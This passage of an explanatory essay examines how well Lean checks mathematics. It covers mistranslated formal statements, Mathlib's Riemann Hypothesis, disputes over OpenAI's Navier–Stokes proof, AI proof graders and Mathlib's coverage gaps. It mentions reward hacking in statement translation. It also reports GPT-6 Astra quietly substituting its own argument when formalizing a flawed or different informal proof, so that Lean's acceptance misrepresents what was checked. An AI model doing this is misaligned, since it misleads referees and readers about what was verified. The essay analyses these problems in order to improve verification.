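The Lean statement also contained a mistake unrelated to the 1s. It required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, while the comment beside it said at least 1. Alexeev noticed this, and Aristotle proved the corrected statement too. The missing condition that made the problem easy was, according to Terence Tao, a key hypothesis that Erdős left out of two of the three papers in which he posed the problem, so even a perfect translation from either of those two would have produced the easier problem.

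Formal Conjectures has several ways to guard against wrong entries. Contributors can add test theorems, which are simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. The guidelines also include a warning about problems where the prover must supply the answer. If the problem is to find which whole numbers have a property P, a prover could answer "the numbers that have property P" and prove this in one line, so a person has to decide whether the answer is informative.

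New definitions need particular care. In the discussion Rute opened in December 2025, Joseph Myers pointed out that the collection included more than 4,000 lines of supporting material not yet in Mathlib. He thought some of the definitions might need more basic theorems to show they were correct. Yaël Dillies, whom Google DeepMind was paying to work on the problem, had started with random graphs and planar graphs because many Erdős problems involve them.

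### Ways to check a statement

The most direct check is for an expert to read the statement. The Lean FRO reviews each new problem for its leaderboard before accepting it. It wants problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib, and it prefers ones with a published informal solution. Both criteria make review easier.

Experts can still mistake a formal statement for the one they expect. For example, a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes a Lean statement that the zeros of the zeta function with positive imaginary part are linearly independent over the rational numbers. This means that no sum of distinct zeros from this set, each multiplied by a fraction, equals 0 unless all the fractions are 0. The better-known conjecture is that the imaginary parts of these zeros are linearly independent. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the version in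 the list is weaker, because a combination of zeros equals 0 only if their real parts cancel as well. The comment in the list matches the code, so the choice may be deliberate, but a reader expecting the familiar conjecture could easily miss the difference.

A language model can translate the Lean statement back into prose, which helps mathematicians who don't read Lean. But it may translate `n - 1` as "n minus 1" without mentioning that the result is 0 when n is 0. The prose would then have the intended meaning even though the Lean statement doesn't.

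Another check is to try to prove the statement's negation. AlphaProof did this throughout training, and once it had disproved a statement, the scheduling program gave that statement no further weight. This catches false statements, including many that omit a condition, but it can't catch the empty theorem about decreasing sequences, because that theorem is true. To catch that, a developer could ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. None of these tests would have caught the problem with the formal statement of Erdős problem 124, which was true and had plenty of examples satisfying its hypotheses, but was easier than the question in the 1996 paper.

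Trying to prove expected consequences of a formal statement can catch one that is too weak. If a conjecture should imply some well-known result but the Lean version doesn't seem to, the translator may have left something out. But a false statement implies everything, so it would pass any such test. The check is therefore more useful alongside an attempt to prove the negation.

Developers with millions of training statements may have to use a model grader to compare each Lean statement with the original. Lean still checks the proof, but the match between the theorem and the problem depends on a language model's judgment. Comparing two short statements is usually easier than grading a long proof, though the grader can still miss a convention or an omitted condition. Suppose the grader in the earlier example passes 90% of right translations and 10% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated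 to how easy a statement is to prove. The share of mistranslations among the proved statements would then fall from two thirds to about a fifth.

That estimate may be too optimistic, because an error that makes a problem only slightly easier could be hard for the grader to spot. A developer who also rewards the translator for passing the comparison would create another opportunity for reward hacking.

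### The Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib

A careless definition of the zeta function would have made the Riemann Hypothesis false. Textbooks often introduce the function as the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots$$

but this converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the hypothesis concerns zeros elsewhere. If someone defined zeta in Lean by this sum alone, the convention about sums that don't converge would make the function 0 at s = 1/4. That would be a counterexample to the hypothesis, since its real part isn't 1/2.

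*Introduction to Formalization*, an earlier student project, avoided the problem by using a related function, 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …. When its terms are added in order, this sum converges for every s with a positive real part, and between real parts 0 and 1 it has the same zeros as zeta. Mathlib instead defines the zeta function on the whole complex plane. Its statement of the hypothesis, slightly rearranged, is short:

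```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one. Mathlib assigns about −0.98, which is not 0, so the exclusion is unnecessary, but a reader doesn't have to know that to trust the statement.

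Most of the risk lies in the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is much longer than the statement. Well before Alpöge's proof, mathematicians had tested the surrounding theory by using it. In the same project that produced the statement, Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem, a result about prime numbers in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. A wrong definition could go unnoticed in one such proof, but it would probably cause problems as people used it to prove more known facts.

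Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" in Alpöge's work. Software can check a proof of Mathlib's statement, but certifying that the statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis takes mathematical judgment.

Andrew Sutherland also tested whether the proof could establish other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports. This is a strong kind of consequence test, because some equivalents don't mention the zeta function at all. One known example says that, for every positive whole number n,

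$$\sigma(n)\le H_n+e^{H_n}\ln H_n$$

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Someone who had a Lean proof of this inequality wouldn't need to trust Mathlib's definition of zeta to believe the result, though they would still need to trust the informal proof that the two statements are equivalent.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, with a written proof and a Lean version. This time the dispute was about whether the official problem is the question mathematicians most want answered.

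The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (a measure of internal friction), and f an outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem with four possible solutions. Statements A and B say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, but they allow a smooth outside force. A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern flows that repeat periodically.

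OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to establish C and D. In the published theorem, the fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without a force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the result doesn't settle the versions without a force. A and C could both be true, because an outside force might cause a breakdown that never happens without one.

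Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that OpenAI had settled Clay's problem but not the main problem about the equations. Diego Córdoba defended the version with a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to some outside force. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* also reports that most mathematicians ignore the version with a force, though Clay's rules allow it.

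In the forced version, one can choose a velocity that blows up, put it into the left side of the first equation, and call the result f. The hard part is keeping f smooth at the moment when the velocity becomes infinite, which requires the large terms on the left to cancel almost perfectly. A Lean statement that required f to be smooth only before that moment would look much like the real one but be far easier to prove.

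Howlett misleadingly describes the result as a loophole that the language model found and exploited. OpenAI says it suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so its researchers had offered the forced version as a valid target. Clay's text already included that version. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves a theorem about flows with two features of OpenAI's construction. A small core of the flow is exactly symmetric around an axis, and the flow's average around that axis satisfies certain limits on how fast it can grow. According to Howlett, the paper was posted nine days after the announcement and proved that OpenAI's method could never solve the version without a force, which is a broader claim than the theorem.

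They proved that such a flow can't blow up if the force is real analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness, and remains suitably bounded. Zero force meets both requirements. An analytic force makes the flow analytic, and an analytic flow that is symmetric in a small region must be symmetric everywhere. The growth limits then apply to the whole flow and rule out a blow-up. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, so the flow can be symmetric in the core but not elsewhere.

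This rules out an unforced blow-up with those two features, but a modified construction that lacks one of them might still work. Constantin and colleagues also say that they haven't verified OpenAI's construction.

Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* says that Lean guarantees the proof's logic, whether or not the proof answers the original question. Even an independently written challenge file based on Clay's text wouldn't have settled this dispute, because a faithful translation of statement C would include the force.

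## Can an informal proof be checked by translating it into Lean?

Even when a Lean statement matches the problem exactly, the Lean proof may not match the proof on paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that "translating a proof into Lean" can mean two things. It can mean writing any Lean proof of the theorem, using the text only as a guide, or it can mean translating the text itself, so that every definition, lemma and step in Lean has the same meaning as its counterpart on paper. Only the second checks the written argument.

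AI systems usually work in a loop like AlphaProof Nexus's, revising the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop penalizes the model for changing the argument. If the informal proof contains a mistake, Lean would reject a faithful translation, so the model has to change the argument to get its code accepted.

### A wrong proof becomes a right one

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but the product is −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument as a Lean proof. Astra found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. A Lean proof along those lines is short:

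```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorization, and `ring` checks it by expanding both sides. A faithful translation would have used `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` there, and `ring` would have failed. Someone told only that Lean accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was right.

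Astra also replaced a correct argument. The theorem was that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Astra's Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that this total equals the sum of the squares of all of A's entries. The Lean proof is simpler, but it doesn't check the change of coordinates in the written proof.

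A mathematician who mainly wants to know whether a theorem is true may welcome such changes. Aristotle made a similar one when it replaced the faulty function in ChatGPT's draft about matching integers. But a referee who has to decide whether a paper is correct needs to know what the system changed.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement came with a paper and Lean code. OpenAI says it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It gave the open problems to groups of agents that ran on an unreleased model and could write and run code. One group of nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex,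 its coding system, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages, produced about 130 billion tokens, and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

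On the day of the announcement, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. This is a fair claim about the theorem, leaving aside the dispute over which version of the problem deserves the prize. It is less fair as a claim about the paper, because the written proof differs from the Lean proof in places.

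One difference concerns a step where the paper solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a smooth function of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each and averages zero, and N is the rate of change in a fixed direction:

$$N=(\sqrt2-1)\frac{\partial}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial}{\partial y_2}$$

The paper and the Lean code both limit how large the derivatives of φ can be, given the derivatives of F. If ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest value of G or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two estimates are

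$$\text{Paper: } \|\varphi\|_m\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_m\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

The paper therefore needs four more derivatives of F than it controls of φ, and the Lean code needs five. To see why, write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has bounded derivatives up to order r, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times |k|⁻ʳ. Solving for φ can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another |k|ᵐ. With r = m + 4, the total is at most a constant times

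$$\sum_{k\ne 0}|k|^{m+1-(m+4)}=\sum_{k\ne0}|k|^{-3}$$

which is finite when k ranges over pairs of whole numbers. The Lean proof uses a sum with |k|⁻⁴ instead, and the extra power costs an extra derivative.

Lean never checked the paper's stronger estimate, so someone who cites that estimate in later work can't rely on the Lean proof. The mismatch otherwise looks harmless. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof evidently reaches the theorem with the weaker estimate. The calculation above also suggests that the stronger estimate is true.

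The other published mismatch is larger. OpenAI's theorem says that no solution stays smooth forever, so it isn't enough to construct one solution that blows up. Another solution with the same starting point and force might stay smooth. The paper rules this out by showing that any two such solutions have the same velocity. It takes their difference w, looks at it in a region whose size grows with R, and bounds a term that involves the pressure. The bounds are

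$$\text{Paper: } \frac{C}{R}\Big[(B+1)B^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B^{3/4}\Big]$$

$$\text{Lean: } C\Big[(B^{1/2}+1)\Big(\frac{A}{R}+\frac1{R^2}\Big)+R^{-7/4}B^{3/4}\Big]$$

where B measures the size of w in the region and A measures how steeply w changes there. The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it. In one respect the Lean result is stronger, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

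The bounds differ because the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem and compensates with an inequality involving the slope of w. Perhaps Astra used this argument because it would otherwise have had to prove the full theorem in Lean first.

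### What the mismatches mean for the paper

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the code guarantees nothing about the written proof, which therefore needs ordinary peer review. They give only two detailed examples but suspect there are more. They also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's Euler proof, though they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

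Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. When they asked Astra about each passage, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told Astra in their prompts that they were already concerned about the translation, which could lead a model to invent a fault, so its answers had to be checked by hand. Still, a model that can find such mismatches when asked could also list them for readers when it publishes a formalization.

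OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and independent researchers were still checking the solution in mid-October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. So OpenAI and its critics agree about the theorem and agree that there is a mismatch. The description of OpenAI's code mentions only "formalizations of the results", which a different proof can provide.

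"Two distinct proofs" may overstate the difference, since the published examples concern supporting estimates, not the main construction. About 10,000 agents and a stronger model took 88 hours to find a proof. It seems unlikely that Astra found an unrelated one in 17 hours, so Astra probably used most of the paper's ideas. If so, the Lean proof is good evidence that the paper's overall strategy works, but weak evidence that any particular lemma is correct as written.

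This distinction matters because mathematicians want to reuse the ideas in a proof, and they will learn those ideas from the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also worry that future AI systems, which train on mathematical papers, could learn from wrong arguments that people had accepted on Lean's authority.

One might instead write the paper from the Lean proof. Mistakes in the prose would then not affect the theorem, but someone would still have to check that the prose matched the code. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis needs this kind of translation, since its details exist mainly as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he doesn't yet fully understand the code and that he warned his summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

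On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Hindustan Times reported that, according to their code repository, the proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Without the certificate, a reader couldn't repeat the whole check, even if the rest of the translation was faithful.

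### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, which they summarize by saying that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is an imaginary textbook that contains a polynomial p. The textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

$$p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

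has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r has no meaning and neither does the remark. Bastounis and colleagues want a faithful translator to translate the remark if n exists and to decline if it doesn't.

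For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the number in the textbook's definition doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

No program can decide in every case whether n exists. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this for all programs and inputs. Later mathematicians showed that for any program, there is a polynomial p such that the equation has a solution exactly when the program finishes on input n. The textbook's n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

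Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the halting problem. A device that solved the halting problem could check only one input at a time, so it would never finish confirming that the program halts on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues then add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n. Each layer makes the question harder, and there is no limit to the number of layers.

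The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer and be right about every possible text. People can't settle every case of the textbook's question either. The theorem doesn't establish how often texts that would defeat a translator appear in real papers. Similarly, no program can decide for every Lean statement whether it has a proof, but AlphaProof and its successors have proved many hard theorems.

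A translator can also be useful without settling the question. A good referee reading the imaginary textbook would ask the author to prove that n exists. A translator could do the same by stating "n exists" as a separate lemma with `sorry` for its proof, which would show the reader exactly what the text had left out.

The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the cubic example or in OpenAI's proof. Those came from a procedure that accepts any valid proof of the same result. Asking for a faithful translation as well might have prevented them. Bastounis and colleagues still describe building a trustworthy translator as a major open problem and say they will publish work on it.

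Practical experience is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and he couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved about 60% of an algebraic geometry book, exactly the parts that were already in Mathlib.

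These are forum comments about individual books, not an audit of all 26. But serious errors remained even though Meta had tried to check that its translations were faithful, mainly with other AI models.

### When the translation fails

A system may fail to turn an informal proof into a Lean proof because the informal proof is wrong, because the system is too weak to fill in the details, or because Mathlib lacks something the proof needs. The failure alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

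Suppose that half of 1,000 informal proofs are right, and that a system finds a Lean proof for 60% of the right ones. It also finds one for 3% of the wrong ones by repairing them. The system then succeeds on 315 proofs, of which 300 (about 95%) were right, and fails on 685, of which 200 (about 29%) were right. In this example, success is strong evidence that the informal proof was right, but failure is much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

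A success is evidence that the informal proof is right only because the system can rarely prove these theorems without a good proof to follow. If the theorems were as easy as the one about x³ − x² − x + 1, the system might succeed 95% of the time whether the informal proof was right or wrong. Half of the successes would then come from wrong proofs, and the reader would learn nothing about the informal proof from Lean's acceptance.

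### Translating one step at a time

Matching each step of the text with its own piece of Lean can make a failure more informative. An early system, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), turned informal proofs into formal outlines and used a prover to fill the gaps. DeepSeek later used outlines similarly. These systems aimed to prove the theorem, but the approach can also help check the text. *LeanPRM* mentions several systems that use it for checking, including Safe (2025), which scores each step of a model's solution in Lean, and LeanTutor (2026), which gives students feedback on each step of their proofs.

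*LeanPRM* uses Lean to produce training data for a model that grades informal proofs. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean. It writes the whole proof before Lean checks any of it, because the researchers wanted to train the grader on real mistakes, which the language model would repair if it had Lean's feedback.

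Lean then finds the first step that fails. The steps before it get the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect". If a model had written the wrong proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 in this way, Lean would have rejected the factorization, and this could have shown the grader that the sentence beside it was wrong.

The procedure can still run into translation problems, because a step can fail in Lean even when the prose is right. A second model call therefore reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. If only the code is wrong, it can try once to repair it. If the whole proof passes, it also checks whether the prose and the Lean have the same meaning.

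*LeanPRM* reports a test in which another model, Claude Opus 5, judged some of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. It then judged individual steps that Lean had rejected, 30 of each of six kinds.

| Reason given for the failure | Steps judged sound, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A substitution in the wrong direction | 28 |
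| A theorem applied where its conditions don't hold | 26 |
| Other failures of the formalization | 26 |
| An automatic tactic that couldn't finish | 23 |
| An unjustified assumption | 13 |
| An invalid inequality | 13 |

The first four kinds are mostly failures of the Lean code, and they accounted for about 36% of the proofs labeled incorrect. The researchers removed them. The last two are the most common mathematical errors, and if Opus 5 is right, more than 40% of those labels are wrong too. Opus 5 may have missed some errors, but the audit supports the view that a success in Lean is generally much easier to interpret than a failure.

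After this and other filtering, 10,634 proofs remained, of which 4,264 were incorrect. The researchers used most of them to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which sees only the prose. It labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

$$r=0.7\,R_{\text{step}}+0.3\,V$$

where V is 1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, R_step is the share of correct steps that the model recognizes, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it recognizes. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong and the model flags only the last. R_step is then 1 × 0.5, and the total reward is 0.65. If it approves all six steps, it earns nothing. If the proof has no error, R_step is 1 only when the model approves every step.

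The next table compares the trained model with the original model and with one trained on PRM800K, a large set of solution steps labeled by people. The first column gives the percentage of 200 proofs, all kept out of training, on which a model labeled every step correctly. The other columns use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
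|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 | 80.7–85.4 |

Training on the Lean-backed labels helped on most tests, but hardly at all on ProcessBench. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while Lean rejects any step that the code doesn't justify.

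The trained grader is still far from reliable on Olympiad proofs. Its score of 66.4 on IMO-GradingBench is a modest improvement over guessing, which would score about 50 on the measure in the table. When it had to choose a correct proof from 16 attempts at the same problem, it succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from Lean, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same proofs with labels from a language model. The improvement might have come partly from training on proofs, since PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer rather than proofs.

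The four commercial models were GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1). All four mislabeled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of proofs that all four mislabeled would be less than one. Some overlap is natural because some proofs are harder to judge than others, but this much suggests either that the models share a weakness or that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

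Two published examples point to both explanations. In one, all four models clearly make the same error by approving every step of a proof that stops before it reaches its conclusion.

The other concerns 1,985 different natural numbers with no prime factor above 23, and the task is to find four whose product is a fourth power. Each number has one of 512 patterns, determined by which of the nine possible primes appear an odd number of times in its factorization. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. Step 5 is the claim that n numbers give at least (n − 512)/2 such pairs, because one can keep removing pairs until at most 512 numbers are left. The benchmark labels this step incorrect because its Lean version failed.

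But the prose of step 5 seems sound, since each removal uses two numbers and produces one pair. The gap appears in step 6, which assumes that the square roots of the pairs' products are all different. The pairs (1, 36) and (4, 9) both have the product 36. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected to step 6, so they seem to have found the real gap and been marked wrong for it. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 missed it and approved every step. Experts would have to read the other 24 proofs to find out how many of the shared errors are the models' mistakes and how many are mistakes in the labels.

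## How much of mathematics can Lean check?

Lean's logic is at least as strong as the usual axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly everything they publish, so the logic isn't the main limit on what Lean can check. If a theorem needs an extra assumption, a Lean author can add it to the theorem as a hypothesis.

In practice, the limit on what Lean can check is how much mathematics people and AI systems have already formalized. A prover can prove a lemma that it needs and Mathlib lacks, but if Mathlib lacks the definition of an object in the theorem itself, nobody can state the theorem in Lean until someone writes that definition. Until then, Lean can't check a proof of the theorem, and a prover can't earn a reward for it.

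### What it takes to define a scheme

Some objects need many definitions. The basic object of modern algebraic geometry is the scheme, which takes several steps to define:

1. Take a commutative ring, such as the integers, whose members one can add, subtract and multiply.
2. Form its prime spectrum, the set of its prime ideals. For the integers, this has one point for each prime number and one more for the ideal that contains only 0.
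3. Define the Zariski topology, which specifies which sets of points are open.
4. Give each open set a ring of functions. For the integers, 1/2 is a function on any open set that leaves out the point for the prime 2.
5. Define a locally ringed space, a more general kind of space with functions attached, and show that the prime spectrum is one.
6. Define a scheme as a locally ringed space in which every point has a neighbourhood that looks like the prime spectrum of some ring.

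Each step also needs lemmas, for instance to show that functions on overlapping open sets fit together. An early Lean project formalized parts of three chapters of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, and got as far as the definition of a scheme. That attempt ran into many problems. Its successor, ramonfmir's *Schemes in Lean*, reworked all the code and improved the treatment of locally ringed spaces.

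### Strong and weak fields

Mathlib had 72,847 theorems at the end of 2021, according to the Lean community's *2021* review, and now has 283,000, nearly four times as many. They are spread very unevenly across subjects. The Lean community's *A mathlib overview* lists many topics in algebra, topology, analysis and combinatorics. In early 2026 it listed only one item for computational complexity and five for algebraic geometry: the prime spectrum, the Zariski topology, locally ringed spaces, schemes, and a theorem called the Nullstellensatz.

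Mathlib has had surprising gaps even in fields it covers well. In *What's missing in Mathlib?*, Kudryashov (2024) listed the residue theorem and the Riemann mapping theorem, both standard in complex analysis courses. Two years later, Mathlib's overview still included neither, although it carries a warning that it may be out of date.

Mathematicians have trouble finding out what Mathlib lacks. De Moura claims in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that fewer than 1,000 definitions separate Mathlib from full coverage of modern research. Wang (2025), in *What is not yet in mathlib?*, described "extreme variation across subfields" and asked for a list of the important missing definitions. Kevin Buzzard expected his project, which formalizes the statements of recent theorems from top journals, to produce such a list, but he wasn't sure it would have anywhere near 1,000 entries.

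That may be further off than it sounds for a library with 135,000 definitions, because the two numbers probably count different things. "Scheme" would be one entry on a list of important concepts, but formalizing it takes many smaller definitions and lemmas. A new definition is also of little use until someone has proved the basic facts about it.

### Missing material or harder problems?

Provers' scores vary by field too, but a low score doesn't always mean the library is missing something. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested provers on 5,560 Lean statements, from Olympiad problems to undergraduate mathematics. The best prover solved 16.46%, and provers did much better in algebra than in calculus. Missing definitions probably don't explain that gap, because Mathlib covers derivatives, integrals and the main theorems about them.

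Algebra may have been easier because one automatic tactic, such as `ring`, can finish many algebraic steps. A calculus proof often has to combine several library theorems and check the conditions of each. Consistent with this, *FormalMATH* found that provers relied too heavily on simple automation. Missing definitions are probably not the main cause of AlphaProof's weakness in Olympiad combinatorics either, since many of those problems involve only finite sets and whole numbers.

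*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) covers one field, abstract and commutative algebra, at three levels of difficulty. According to *REAL-Prover* (2025), the easiest set, FATE-M, uses only definitions and lemmas already in Mathlib. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model found at least one valid Lean proof in 64 attempts, and how often PhD students and postdoctoral researchers solved the harder problems in prose.

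| | FATE-M (textbook exercises) | FATE-H (graduate level) | FATE-X (PhD qualifying exams or harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3.0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 51.3% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| People, in prose | Not tested | 73% | 21% |

About 38% of the problems in FATE-X need definitions that Mathlib lacked, such as that of a Gorenstein ring. The problem files supply these definitions, but a prover has to derive every useful fact about them. This extra work can't fully explain the zero scores, because the models also failed on all the problems that needed no new definitions.

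Jiang and colleagues also had experts read the informal reasoning that four of the models wrote before their Lean code, and it was correct much more often than the code. The most common errors in the code were references to things that don't exist in Mathlib and poor use of Lean. A reference might fail because Mathlib lacks the result, or because the model misremembered the name of a theorem that is there. Either way, many of these failures came from writing the proof in Lean rather than from the mathematics.

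*FATE* can't separate the effect of the library from that of difficulty, but *TaoBench* (2026) comes closer by stating each theorem with two sets of definitions, Mathlib's and Terence Tao's. One theorem concerns backwards induction. If a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every natural number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved the version with Mathlib's definitions in 64 of 128 attempts and the version with Tao's in none. The prover could use Mathlib's existing theorems only in the first version.

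The FATE and *TaoBench* provers date from 2025, and newer models can build much more of the missing material themselves. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course materials. It selected theorems that Mathlib didn't directly cover. Human experts wrote the formal statements and the definitions needed for them, and each model received the informal proof. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can formalize a known argument and build whatever the argument needs.

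GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the tasks, or 82%, with a budget of up to $200 per task. Fifty-nine of the tasks were not completed by any model. Arnal and colleagues found little evidence that models were better in some fields than in others. How much a model had to build mattered more. In Astra's solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and the longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer other models solved it.

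Arnal and colleagues chose theorems close enough to Mathlib for a model to make progress, which left out topics almost entirely missing from Mathlib. Astra's 82% is therefore not an estimate for all of advanced mathematics.

Nearly three quarters of Astra's solutions introduced new definitions. These need less scrutiny than definitions in the theorem's statement, because a bad definition in the statement changes what the theorem means. If a definition used only inside the proof is bad, Lean still either rejects the proof or accepts a valid proof of the original theorem.

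### Practice where the library is good

Missing lemmas can make rewards very rare. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt when Mathlib contains everything it needs. In another field, it faces an equally hard theorem but must first prove five missing lemmas, with a 50% chance of success on each. Its chance per attempt is then

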